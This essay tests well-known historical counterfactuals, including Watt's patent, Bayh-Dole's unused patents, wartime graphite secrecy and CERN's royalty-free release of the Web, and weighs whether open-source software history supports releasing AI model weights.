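Open-source advocates adopted the steam engine story, which the Open Source Initiative's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* calls a natural experiment. The "duty" of steam engines, the work they did per unit of coal, rose by 3.8 percent a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5 percent a year from 1814 to 1852, when inventors chose not to patent their improvements.

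Neither set of numbers shows what the patent did. If the horsepower installed each year had grown by a constant 5.7 percent, with no change in 1800, the average for the second 30 years would still have been more than five times the average for the first, which is the increase Boldrin and Levine report. The Open Source Initiative's first period includes 13 years in which the patent had already expired. From 1811, engineers in Cornwall published monthly reports on their engines' performance, so the later improvement may have come from sharing data rather than from the absence of patents.

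The economists George Selgin and John Turner have criticized Boldrin and Levine's account of Watt's patent in three papers. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), they wrote that the claim of a two-decade delay rested on a distorted summary of the record. Boldrin and Levine revised their account for the book, but in *Watt, Again?* Selgin and Turner found many of the same faults in the new version. The most useful of the three papers is *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011). In it, they accept that high-pressure engines developed only after the patent expired, but attribute this to other factors, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. The patent may even have hastened their development, because high-pressure engines can work without a condenser, which gave engineers who wanted to avoid paying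 Watt a reason to build them.

The two sides also disagree about what the patent covered. According to *Intellectual Steam* (Organizations and Markets, 2010), Boldrin and Levine think it was broad enough to block rival designs, while Selgin and Turner reply that British law at the time allowed patents only on specific devices, such as the condenser, and not on general ideas. Bottomley's *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* (2021) uses archives to argue that Watt and his partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, went to court reluctantly and were willing to license.

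Boulton's role creates a cotenability problem. He financed Watt on the strength of the patent, so a history without the patent may also lack the money that turned the condenser into a working business. A smaller change is to suppose that Parliament refused the extension in 1775 and the patent ended in 1783. But Boulton might then have declined to invest, and the argument that the patent blocked rivals depends on Watt's engine still spreading.

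Watt acted against competitors, notably Jonathan Hornblower, and historians may still find that this delayed particular engines. But nobody has shown that it delayed the Industrial Revolution, and the before-and-after figures would look much the same without such a delay.

### The 28,000 unused patents

The best-known statistic in favor of university patents comes from the debate over the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. The Act allowed universities, other nonprofit organizations and small businesses, by default, to own the patents on inventions that federal money had paid for (Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan, *Universities*, 2018). Supporters told Congress that the government had accumulated about 28,000 patents and licensed fewer than 5 percent of them. They concluded that inventions go to waste when no company can get exclusive rights.

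Later retellings exaggerated the statistic. IPWatchdog's *Bayh-Dole* (2013) quotes Birch Bayh, one of the two senators the Act is named after, as saying that the 28,000 patents had cost $10 billion and that "not one penny ever reached the consumer". The article adds that nobody had licensed any patent before the Act. The original statistic contradicts this, because 5 percent of 28,000 is 1,400. Universities also already held patents. They received 390 in 1980, according to Morriss and Meiners, and some federal agencies had been letting them keep their inventions under individual agreements.

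Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor, raised a deeper objection in the 1990s, and the economist Bhaven Sampat has made it too. The 28,000 patents came largely from companies working for the Defense Department, not from universities. The department generally let its contractors keep the rights to their inventions if they wanted them, so the government ended up with the patents that contractors had turned down.

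A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a collection can be. Suppose contractors make 1,000 inventions, of which 100 are commercially useful, and companies will use those 100 no matter who owns the patents. The contractors keep the patents on 200 inventions, including 80 of the useful ones. The government gets the other 800, of which 20 are useful.

| Owner | Inventions | In commercial use | Share in use |
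|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Government | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

Contractors seem to be 16 times as good at getting inventions used, even though ownership made no difference to whether any of the inventions was used. The same kind of selection bias made gene patents look helpful in a simple comparison.

Licences are also a poor measure of use, because the government seldom sued anyone for using its patents and a company could often do without a licence. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the development of the US Navy's nuclear submarines, opposed the bill because he believed publicly funded work should be freely available. He told Congress that the nuclear industry had developed without relying on patents.

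Defenders of the Act know the objection. A 2009 trade-journal article, later an exhibit in the gene-patent case *Association For Molecular Pathology v. United States Patent and Trademark Office*, lists it among the critics' main arguments and responds that the Act is generally believed to have been very successful. Defenders can also point to a real fault in the old system, under which an inventor who asked an agency for ownership might wait 18 months for an answer. More recently, ITIF's *Federal Tech Transfer Law Pays Tremendous Dividends* (2025) credits universities with 141,000 patents, 18,000 start-ups and up to $1 trillion in GDP between 1996 and 2020.

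Those figures begin 16 years after the Act, so they allow no comparison with the period before it, and they include the full value of inventions that universities might have passed on to companies in some other way. University patents did rise from 390 in 1980 to more than 3,000 in 2010. But the total number of patents issued grew about three and a half times over those years, and the Supreme Court's 1980 decision to allow patents on living organisms opened a new field in which universities were strong. The Act also has drawbacks. Sampat, in *Private Parts*, mentions the controversy over high prices for drugs based on taxpayer-funded academic patents.

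It is still unclear whether Bayh-Dole did more good than harm. The 28,000 patents are not evidence either way, because most of them covered different kinds of inventions, from different kinds of laboratories, than those the act was meant to affect.

### The secret graphite measurements

A nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. During the Second World War the choice was between graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Their colleague Leo Szilard wanted the result kept from Germany, and Columbia did not publish it. Szilard later told the story in *Reminiscences* (1968). In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured absorption in graphite and got a much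 higher figure. Germany chose heavy water and never had a working reactor. On the popular account, Fermi's paper would have exposed Bothe's mistake, so secrecy kept Germany from a reactor and perhaps from a bomb.

People now use the story in arguments about AI. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses Szilard's campaign for secrecy to argue that AI companies must protect their research from China. *New report* (2015), from the AI risk institute MIRI, introduces the institute's study of Szilard's efforts, which looked for lessons about advanced AI. Future of Life Institute's *New report* summarizes the study, which found that Szilard's secret 1934 patent on the chain reaction achieved nothing, but that his other attempts at secrecy were "more successful".

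In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the German reports and recalculated the measurements. They do not set out to test Szilard's policy, but they reject the idea that Bothe's error decided the matter, and the argument for the policy depends on that idea.

Bothe measured an absorption of 9.2 millibarns per atom, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron, in the purest graphite that Siemens could make in quantity. He burned some of the graphite, found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe's figure for carbon was too high, mainly because boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, escapes when graphite burns, so the ash contained too little of it. Fermi encountered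 the same puzzle that month when he measured American ash. Both sides also used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which Park and colleagues corrected for.

| Material | Absorption after correction (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 4.1 |
| Graphite from the Speer company, 1942 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGS/AGX) | 5.5 |
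| Siemens graphite that Bothe tested | 7.7 |

Bothe was right about the graphite he had, although he was wrong about carbon in general. At 7.7 millibarns, that graphite was barely below the calculated limit, and a reactor built with it would have been impractically large. The Americans solved the problem by making graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Their wartime priority was also high enough to let them take over the production of the country's largest graphite company. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was already short of coke.

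The German army also learned about the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, detected it in the Siemens graphite within months of Bothe's experiment. When the army reviewed the project in February 1942, its report mentioned the boron but called purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. By then Germany faced a long war, and the army wanted only projects that would produce results soon. The army handed the work to a civilian ministry, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water.

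Even Fermi's secret number was less secret than it seems. He had measured 3.0 millibarns, the same figure Werner Heisenberg had estimated in a report to the German army in December 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi got his value by mistake, because a repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

A published measurement could still have made a difference. Bothe might have trusted it more than Heisenberg's estimate and looked for boron a year before the army made its decision. Göttingen researchers had already found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron. But they had proposed making only a few kilograms, and the Americans ordered 250 tons of graphite for their first reactor. German secrecy may have done more than American secrecy to keep Bothe from looking for boron. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned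 of Hanle's result.

For a published number to have led to a German reactor, the army would also have had to find the coke and change its priorities in the middle of a war, which is far from a minimal rewrite of history. Graphite was also not the only route. Ord (2022), in a list of what an atomic bomb required, treats graphite and heavy-water reactors as alternatives, and Germany was still working on a heavy-water reactor. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, argues more generally that Germany's lack of a bomb is not strong evidence that Allied secrecy worked.

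The evidence does not support the claim that Germany would have had a reactor if Columbia had published. Szilard's advice against publishing may still have been wise, even if it changed nothing, because he could not have known in 1940 how short of coke Germany would be, and secrecy had few drawbacks.

### How the stories went wrong

The errors in these stories are of four types, and each calls for a different check.

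| Failure | Clearest example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | No government patent was ever licensed before 1980 | Find the earliest record of the figure |
| Ignored substitute | A shortage of pure coke would have stopped a German graphite reactor anyway | Ask what else would have led to the same result |
| Wrong cause | Patents, not low military spending, held back American aviation | See whether the outcome moved with the supposed cause or with something else |
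| Comparison of unlike groups | Patents that contractors kept and patents that they turned down | Ask how each case came to be in its group |

The argument that Watt's patent delayed high-pressure steam is probably wrong about the cause, and it also relies on comparing two periods that differed in much more than patent law. People who believed that American growth needed railroads ignored canals. Bill Gates ignored the patent exchanges he himself recommended when he claimed that early patents would have brought software to a standstill.

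Factual errors are the easiest to correct, but correcting them often doesn't refute the argument. Bayh's conclusion would have sounded just as convincing if he had said "very little" instead of "not one penny". Ignoring substitutes or comparing unlike groups does more harm, because every fact in the story can be true.

Repetition made several of these claims look better supported than they were, because later books that rely on the same interested source add no independent evidence. Howells and Katznelson trace the aviation story to letters that government officials wrote in 1917, when the government wanted cheaper licences. The story of Bothe's blunder comes in large part from Heisenberg, who had led much of the research himself and blamed Bothe after the war.

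### Why there is no failure rate

These four cases can't show how often such claims turn out to be wrong, because this section includes only claims that someone has disputed. The overall rate would be useful to know, since a legislator could reasonably ignore the next such claim if 80 percent of them were wrong.

Nobody has drawn a fair sample of historical claims to check. Researchers tend to check claims that are famous, matter to a current dispute, or looked doubtful to begin with. Suppose advocates have made 1,000 historical claims, of which 100 are wrong, and critics check 50 of the most suspicious and find that 30 are wrong. The error rate is 60 percent among the checked claims but 10 percent overall. Selective checking can also understate the error rate. If critics check only famous claims, and those became famous because they were well documented, obscure claims may be wrong more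 often.

Advocates also choose which histories to tell. People cite Linux as a success of open code much more often than they cite Stallman's Hurd, which began earlier and never found many users. ITIF counts 18,000 university start-ups, but a reader also needs to know how many failed and how many would have started without university patents. A collection of success stories leaves out the projects that had the same openness or exclusive rights but failed, and those projects would be the evidence against the claim.

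Even with a fair sample, researchers would have to decide what counts as a failure. The Wright story, for example, is wrong if it means that patents crippled an industry but possibly right if it means only that they deterred a few companies.

Researchers could do a better study by listing every what-if claim in, say, ten years of congressional hearings on patents and software, choosing some at random, and writing down exactly what each one asserts before looking at the evidence. Historians with opposing views on patents could then judge each claim separately. If ten of 50 claims proved wrong, the estimated failure rate would be 20 percent, give or take about 11 percentage points. A legislator could then tell whether such claims are usually sound, but not whether any particular one is.

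## One claim checked step by step: the Web without CERN's free release

On 30 April 1993 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gave up its rights to the basic software of the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the Web there, later said the decision to let everyone use it royalty-free was crucial. Without that decision, he said, the investment that built the Web "simply would never have happened, and we wouldn't have the Web today" (CERN's tenth-anniversary press release, carried by SpaceNews, 2003).

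This is a necessity claim, and few people know the history better than Berners-Lee. He has also made a milder claim, that the Web "would probably not have taken off" as a proprietary technology under his control, which Ramskov (2001) quoted in a plea for patent-free Web standards. Popular accounts tend to use the strong version. According to Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today*, the Web "exploded across the universe" with the single step of CERN's free release.

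Checking the claim takes six steps: specify the antecedent, specify the outcome, find the nearest comparison, list what else changed, list the substitutes, and only then judge how probable each version is.

### Step 1: What CERN would have done instead

Without the release, CERN might have charged for the software, let people use it free under a licence with conditions, or made no statement.

The last of these was the situation before April 1993. Berners-Lee had put the software online for free download in August 1991, according to iRights.info's *The World Wide Web*. CERN's managers had earlier circulated a price of 100 to 200 Swiss francs per package, but the Web had so few users that the income would not have covered the cost of the paperwork.

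Fees came up again later. Robert Cailliau, Berners-Lee's first collaborator on the Web, recalls several pricing proposals. He says in *Twenty years of a free and open www* that the two men also discussed buying the software from CERN and starting a company. The best evidence that fees were considered is *World-Wide Web distribution conditions*, a draft dated 22 January 1993 that gave prices in ECU, the accounting currency that preceded the euro. In it, Berners-Lee and Cailliau (1993) asked CERN officials to authorize the terms so that they could answer several outstanding requests. They understood that the officials had already agreed in principle.

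| Who uses the software | Terms in the January draft |
|---|---|
| Particle physicists anywhere, and universities in CERN's member states | Free |
| Anyone who publishes free information on the internet | Free |
| People who only read | 50 ECU per computer for CERN's NeXT or Macintosh browser |
| A company that uses the Web only internally | 500 ECU for a single licence, 25,000 ECU for up to 500 users |
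| A company that builds the software or its ideas into products | A fifth of CERN's development cost, or shared source code, or at least six months of a programmer's work |

The same draft made three basic components available without charge: a text-only browser, a basic server (the program that sends out pages) and a library of shared code. It put them under Richard Stallman's GNU licences, which let anyone use and change a program but require those who distribute a changed version to keep it free. CERN released the same three components in April, and the main change for them since January was the removal of the licence conditions.

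The draft was confusing, though, because one chapter required a company that built the shared code into a product to compensate CERN, while another let it use the same code for free if it followed the GNU terms. A cautious company lawyer would probably have advised waiting.

Berners-Lee and Cailliau dropped the conditions partly because of a rival system called Gopher. *The web's most important decision* (The History of the Web) reports that Berners-Lee had been discussing an open-source licence with CERN, but asked for a release without restrictions after Gopher's owner announced fees. According to iRights.info, CERN also worried that large companies would ignore the Web if they saw any legal risk.

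The January draft is therefore a good antecedent. It easily passes the minimal-rewrite rule because it requires only that the same officials had a different document in front of them. Cotenability is less certain. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) points out that CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results or make them "generally available", although the people who wrote the price list evidently thought fees were compatible with that. CERN also withdrew from Web development after its member states approved a large new accelerator in 1994, so it might not have collected fees for long.

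CERN soon adopted a free licence with conditions, so there is some evidence about how the Web would have grown under one. In November 1994 CERN kept the copyright on a new version of its server and required anyone who reused the code to credit CERN. Smith and Flückiger explain in *Licensing the Web* that CERN wanted to stop companies from claiming the software as their own. The number of Web sites still more than doubled in the next six months. But requiring credit is a much lighter condition than the GNU terms, and the Web was already well established.

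Berners-Lee's statement best fits the scenario in which CERN charged a fee. François Flückiger, who took over CERN's Web team in 1994, pointed out that Berners-Lee had spoken of "royalty free" access, not the public domain (recorded by Dimou (2023) in *IT Historical Narratives*). Using the statement to argue against GNU licences goes beyond what Berners-Lee said.

### Step 2: What would have failed

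"The Web" can mean the system from CERN, in which people write pages in a format called HTML and computers exchange them using rules called HTTP. It can also mean any worldwide hypertext system, in which readers follow links between documents. In political speeches it often means mass use of the internet for everything people now do online.

OSnews' *twenty years ago the web was donated to mankind* quotes CERN's James Gillies, who believes that without the release there would have been "web-like things" owned by Microsoft, Apple or some other company, and no single open standard. Berners-Lee similarly told Times Higher Education, in *Web driver issues free ticket to ride*, that if somebody else had invented the Web first, a publisher would have taken up the idea as a proprietary system.

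Both men thus assume some kind of worldwide hypertext would have existed anyway. They claim it would have been worse, because readers would have faced several incompatible systems or authors would have needed a company's permission to publish. The loss could have been large, but this is a reduction claim, and evidence for it does not show that people would have had no online shops or newspapers.

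### Step 3: What happened to Gopher

Gopher is the closest thing to a comparison case. Programmers at the University of Minnesota released it in 1991, a few months before the Web became public. Users chose from menus that led to documents on computers around the world. In early 1993 it was much more popular than the Web.

In February or early March 1993, the university announced that commercial users would have to pay. The mathematician John Franks calculated that a scholarly journal would owe 7.5 percent of its gross receipts plus $5,000 a year. In *FYI* (1993), Franks thought there was a good chance that greed had killed Gopher, and he saw an opportunity for the Web. Cailliau later wrote that Gopher use "stagnated" once the university asked for royalties. Bob Alberti, one of Gopher's programmers, said in MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) that the episode "socially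 killed Gopher".

The traffic figures do not show stagnation. Most of them come from NSFNET, the publicly funded backbone of the American internet, and Cal Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* collects many of them. MIT's *Web Growth Summary* gives the number of Web sites that a program called the Wanderer found by following links.

| Date | Event | Web | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | First version of the Mosaic browser soon follows | 0.002% of backbone packets, 127th among services | Well ahead of the Web |
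| February–March 1993 | Minnesota announces fees | | |
| 30 April 1993 | CERN releases the Web software | More than 70 servers a week later | |
| June 1993 | | 130 sites; 0.25% of packets, 21st | |
| September 1993 | | 16th | 10th |
| December 1993 | Mosaic's official release was in November | 623 sites | Traffic up 997% over the year |
| April 1994 | Web traffic passes Gopher's at about this time | | 6,958 servers |
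| June 1994 | | 2,738 sites | Growth is ending |
| December 1994 | | 10,022 sites | Traffic is falling |

Gopher traffic grew 997 percent in the year of the announcement, to about eleven times its earlier level, while total traffic on the backbone nearly doubled. Gopher began to shrink only in the second half of 1994, more than a year after the announcement and a few months after the Web had overtaken it.

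A slower effect is still possible. Sanders (1994), in *WWW packet count info and history*, plotted monthly traffic from January 1993 to September 1994 and found that Gopher's followed a fairly straight line while the Web's doubled about every four months. A rising straight line means a falling growth rate. If traffic climbs steadily from 1 unit to 11 in one year and to 21 in the next, its annual growth drops from 1,000 percent to 91 percent. The plot starts only a month or two before the announcement, so we can't tell whether the fees ended a period of exponential growth for Gopher.

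The figures also have known faults. *PS chart*, a graph that circulated among Gopher's users in 1993, came with warnings that it covered only the American backbone and missed servers with non-standard settings. Lee adds that one Web page can consist of many files, so traffic counts exaggerate the Web's use. Around the time the Web passed Gopher in traffic, there were still more than twice as many Gopher servers as Web sites.

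A bigger problem is that the fees affected few people. Universities and other non-commercial users paid nothing, and Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, corrected a magazine that had suggested otherwise in September 1993. He explained that commercial sites needed a licence only for Minnesota's own server software, and that other programmers had written free alternatives (McCahill 1993, *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*). Companies were also rare online. In June 1993 only about two of the 130 Web sites (1.5 percent) had commercial (.com) addresses. If Gopher's users were similar, a fee on companies could hardly have shown up in that year's traffic.

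By January 1996 half of all Web sites had .com addresses. The Gopher figures from 1993 therefore can't show what a fee would have done to the Web when companies arrived. We have only scattered recollections about that. A former IBM employee recalls in Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013) that his team chose the Web over Gopher partly because they feared running a Gopher server might require a licence. But he also remembers that publishing on Gopher was more complicated.

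### Step 4: What else changed in the same months

Mosaic is the main rival explanation. Programmers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois put the first version online in early 1993. It showed pictures within the text of a page and had a back button. By 1994 people were downloading 1,600 copies a day. Paul Lindner, another of Gopher's programmers, recalls taking black-and-white slides about Gopher to Princeton in September 1993 and finding himself speaking after somebody who presented the Web in full color.

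CERN's release cannot have caused Mosaic. Berners-Lee (1993) already called Mosaic popular in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*, his announcement of 7 May, a week after the release. He counted more than 14 browsers for different kinds of computers. He reported that traffic on CERN's own Web server had more than doubled every four months for the past two years, which is at least a 64-fold increase before CERN gave up any rights.

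CERN nevertheless says in its online timeline that the release had an "immediate effect", citing more than 500 servers by late 1993. Growth at the rate before the release could explain much of that. In *Latest NSFnet trends*, Berners-Lee (1993) counted around 75 registered servers on 14 June, six weeks after the release, which was hardly more than in May. The register was incomplete, since the Wanderer found 130 sites that month. For the rest of the year, the number of sites took less than three months to double. Growth may really have accelerated, but Mosaic was spreading at the same time.

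Other changes favored the Web. Modem speeds doubled in 1994, which made the wait for pictures bearable. New search engines indexed Web pages but often left out Gopher. Minnesota kept only six people on Gopher, and they also had to answer the university's computer help line. Lee thinks these causes reinforced one another and rejects any single explanation.

Some observations would help to separate the effect of licensing from that of Mosaic.

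| Observation | If licensing decided it | If Mosaic decided it | What we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who left Gopher | Mainly companies, which faced fees | Universities as much as companies | Universities left too |
| What they used instead | Often one of the free Gopher servers | The Web | Mostly the Web |
| When the Web's growth accelerated | After 30 April 1993 | As each version of Mosaic came out | Its share rose 125-fold from January to June, which covers both |
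| What people with text-only screens did | Left Gopher like everyone else | Stayed with Gopher longer | Unknown |

The first two rows favor Mosaic, but only moderately. The University of Houston's libraries, for example, owed no fee but stopped maintaining their Gopher server and sent readers to their Web site. But so much material was on the Web by then that the libraries might have moved regardless of what had started the trend. Testing the third row would require the monthly traffic counts for early 1993, and testing the fourth would require records of which browsers people used at universities that still relied on text terminals.

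CERN's free release and Mosaic could also both have been necessary. NCSA started Mosaic without any promise from CERN, but a company deciding in 1994 whether to sell browsers had more to lose. Many browsers used CERN's shared code, and without a clear statement of its rights, the company might have had to rewrite that code.

### Step 5: What could have taken the Web's place

The nearest substitute for CERN's software was new software that followed the same standards. Cailliau writes that he and Berners-Lee had no patentable product, only standards and a few programs that used them. Copyright would have protected CERN's code but would not have stopped a company from writing its own program to read HTML. According to CERN's newsletter of May 1993, one reason for the release was that developers might otherwise all have rewritten the code and made "incompatible mistakes". A fee would therefore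 have been a greater threat to compatibility than to the Web's existence. The January draft also exempted browsers written outside CERN, which would have included Mosaic.

Gopher was the most obvious replacement for the Web. According to Lee, many of Mosaic's features soon appeared in Gopher programs. Berners-Lee had proposed combining the two systems in March 1992, but McCahill declined after looking at the Web, which then had no pictures and ran on few computers. If CERN had also charged companies, Gopher's fees would not have put it at a disadvantage.

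There were other candidates for the Web's role. According to The History of the Web, researchers had built several hypertext systems by the mid-1980s, but for single computers or small groups. At the 1992 meeting where Berners-Lee presented the Web to internet engineers, others presented WAIS and Prospero, two other systems for finding information online. Gopher's programmers thought that Hyper-G, from Austria, was better than both Gopher and the Web. Hyper-G never became popular, so technical quality was not enough for a system to succeed.

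Commercial online services such as AOL already had paying customers. According to Scientific American's *Remembering the Day the World Wide Web Was Born*, the general public came to the Web only in the mid-1990s, when companies including Netscape and AOL mailed out free discs with browser software. Without a free Web to offer, AOL would have had good reason to expand its own closed service, which is roughly the outcome Gillies and Berners-Lee feared.

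Meanwhile, the internet was opening to business for reasons unrelated to CERN. Morris (2026), in *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet*, notes that Congress widened the permitted uses of NSFNET in 1992. The network's limits on commercial activity ended when it closed three years later. Its traffic was also growing before the Web succeeded. By the totals in Horvath (1995), *Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!*, traffic rose 2.1-fold in the year to January 1992, 2.0-fold in the next year and 1.9-fold in the year of CERN's release. The Web accounted for a negligible share of that traffic until 1993. However, scientists sending large files could account for much of the early growth, so the number of users may not have risen as fast.

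### Step 6: How probable each version is

The percentages below are the author's judgement, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably differ by a factor of two. The column on fees covers a scenario in which CERN adopts the January draft and charges companies until the end of 1995.

| What goes wrong | Fees for companies | Free under GNU licences | No statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt CERN's Web at least a year later | 50% | 15% | 25% |
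| Some other system is dominant in 2000 | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| No worldwide hypertext system is widely used in 2000 | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Mass use of the internet comes at least a year later | 15% | 5% | 5% |

The best-supported claim is that fees could well have delayed companies. The prices were modest (25,000 ECU for 500 users, or 50 ECU each), but a company could not have been sure what it owed, and the reaction to Gopher's fees shows how much mistrust even a limited charge could cause. The figure is no higher than 50 percent because companies could have used outside browsers or written their own software. If CERN had made no statement, companies would still have faced uncertainty, but no fees.

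Berners-Lee's necessity claim corresponds to the second row. Gopher, AOL or Microsoft might have had about a 40 percent chance of establishing a different system first if the Web had been delayed by a year, and a 10 percent chance if it had not. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25 percent. On this estimate, CERN's Web would probably have won even with fees, but the release removed a serious risk at almost no cost. Letters from 1993 in which companies refused to invest because of the Web's legal status would justify a higher figure, and they might be found among the outstanding requests that Berners-Lee mentioned in January.

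CERN's free release very probably didn't decide whether the world got hypertext, because so many groups were already working on it. The claim that the release improved the result is easier to defend. If CERN had charged fees, there might have been a 15 percent chance that one company owned the main system in 2000, which is most of the 25 percent in the second row.

Mass use of the internet depended more on cheaper computers, faster modems and the end of limits on commerce than on CERN's free release, and all three would have come anyway. Without the release, mass use could still have arrived a year or more later, because a set of incompatible services might have given fewer people a reason to go online.

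## Whether a lesson from the past carries over to open-weight AI

Even if historians proved that the Web needed CERN's free release, legislators would still have to ask whether releasing a model's weights works the same way. This is a question of external validity, or whether a result found in one setting holds in another, and the third premise of the argument for openness depends on the answer.

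The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a cause usually needs support factors, other conditions that must be in place before it can produce its effect. In the 1980s, for example, Tennessee randomly assigned schoolchildren to smaller or larger classes, and those in the smaller classes learned more. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but evaluators could find only small gains. The Tennessee experiment was sound, but California was short of some support factors. Its schools suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, and many of the new teachers were not fully qualified.

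The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can calculate the effect in a new setting from results in an old one. In the simplest case, the effect depends on a single feature z, and

effect in the new setting = Σ<sub>z</sub> (effect where the feature is z) × (share of the new setting where it is z).

Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by 5 points under an experienced teacher and by 1 point under a novice. A trial in which 90 percent of the teachers are experienced will show a gain of 4.6 points, but a state where only half are experienced should expect a gain of 3. The state can calculate this only if the trial measured the effect separately for each kind of teacher, and if experience changes the effect by the same amount in both places. If the trial had included no novices, the state could not have used it to predict the effect under them.

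Nobody has measurements like these for AI. The software studies did not separate out projects that resemble a large AI model, and the few studies of released weights lack a good comparison group. We can only ask which features probably made open code succeed and check whether open-weight models share them.

### Was tight control the old belief?

Sharing source code was "mostly the default situation" in the first four decades of digital computers, according to Kelkar (2026) in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, so the July letter needs correcting where it says open-source pioneers challenged a prevailing belief in tight control. Customers in those decades bought a machine and wrote much of the software themselves. Manufacturers often gave them source code to start from, because programs written for one computer rarely ran on another. AT&T later licensed Unix to universities for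 as little as $150. Muffett recalls that people largely ignored the licence restrictions and that programmers hoarded illicit copies.

The signatories are right that by the 1980s many people believed in tight control. Siegel remembers this as "the conventional view of the time". However, his essay isn't independent support for the letter, because he founded Open Athena, one of the signatories. The letter's sentence about the old belief also closely resembles one in the essay. It would be more accurate to say that the pioneers revived an older practice after companies had begun to abandon it.

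In one respect the correction helps the signatories, since it adds decades in which software advanced while people shared source code. But it also suggests that manufacturers shared code because they made their money from hardware. Giving code away cost them little and made their machines more useful. Nvidia is in a similar position today because it sells chips, but a company that sells access to its own model gives up revenue when it releases the weights. Chinese developers still release their weights, perhaps because they see this as the best way to win users from American models, as Masnick (2026) suggests on the technology blog Techdirt. That motive could disappear once they have the users.

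Kelkar's main point is that open source failed at its original goal. Stallman's movement wanted to give freedom to all computer users, but software developers gained the most. The success of open source is therefore not enough to show that open weights would let ordinary people control their own AI.

### Open code and open weights compared

Torvalds began Linux as a student with a personal computer, and the Jolitzes released a rival system, 386BSD, within a year. When they were slow to update it, other programmers carried on the work. Training a leading AI model from scratch, however, takes a large cluster of specialised chips, so volunteers will struggle to produce the next version themselves if a company stops releasing its models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* therefore calls for public infrastructure to build and deliver open models.

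The high cost of training a leading model also strengthens the case for openness in one way, because universities could not have trained one themselves. They could have found another free Unix, but their best hope of replacing an open model is another company's release.

Outsiders also cannot inspect or repair a model as thoroughly as a program. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read and rewrite the faulty lines. Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous advice can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), but usually cannot tell which of its billions of numbers caused the advice. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that nobody can fully study a model without its training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Its example is Olmo, a language model whose developer, Ai2, released all of these.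 Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorized or forgot it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

The Open Source Initiative promotes its own, stricter definition of open-source AI, so it has an interest in this argument. It credits the freedoms to use, study, modify and share software with creating $8.8 trillion in value, an estimate that assumes every firm would otherwise rewrite every package alone. But if all four freedoms were necessary for open code's success, a release that provides only some of them may achieve less.

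Improvements to an open-weight model are also harder to return to the original project than improvements to open-source software. Two programmers can each write a driver for Linux, and the next version can include both. Two companies that fine-tune the same model, one for law and one for medicine, can't combine their changes as easily. O'Reilly thinks such differences in design matter as much as licences. Unix attracted many collaborators under a proprietary licence because it had a small core to which people could add their own tools. OpenOffice, a free set of office programs, never attracted much of a community because it was one large block.

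Weights are also one large block, but outsiders can add to the software around them. Brookings calls this software a harness and cites Claude Code, which turns Anthropic's closed model into a programming tool. Brookings argues that open weights let anyone build a harness for a specialised task, while the owner of a closed model will build only a few. This overstates the difference, because outside developers can also build tools on closed models over the internet, although they need the owner's permission and cannot change the model itself.

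Nobody can recall published code or weights. The signatories admit in Microsoft's copy of the letter that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse". With most software this matters little, because the people at risk from a fault are its users, who want to install the repair. But a person who uses a model to plan an attack will keep the dangerous version, and the victims didn't choose the model and can't update it.

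Some open code has the same problem, including hacking tools that both criminals and security teams use. Experience with those tools is a better guide to the risks of open weights than the history of Linux, though it is mostly about cyberattacks. Defenders can sometimes repair a program and distribute the new version within days, but they can't vaccinate a population that quickly.

### The case for open weights

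Most of the signatories' arguments are about the present. They argue that open weights let organisations choose a cheap model for a simple task, keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. An incident a month before the letter supports the last point. The Next Web reports that a US export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality, and that Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it had no practical way to apply the rule on a shared cloud service. A customer running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it.

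The signatories base their claim about safety on the history of open-source software. They write that it showed that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", and they expect the same of models. Their claim about software is modest, since they write only that openness can be safer. But the software became safer because outsiders could repair it and users wanted the repairs, so the comparison works best for accidental faults and worst for deliberate misuse.

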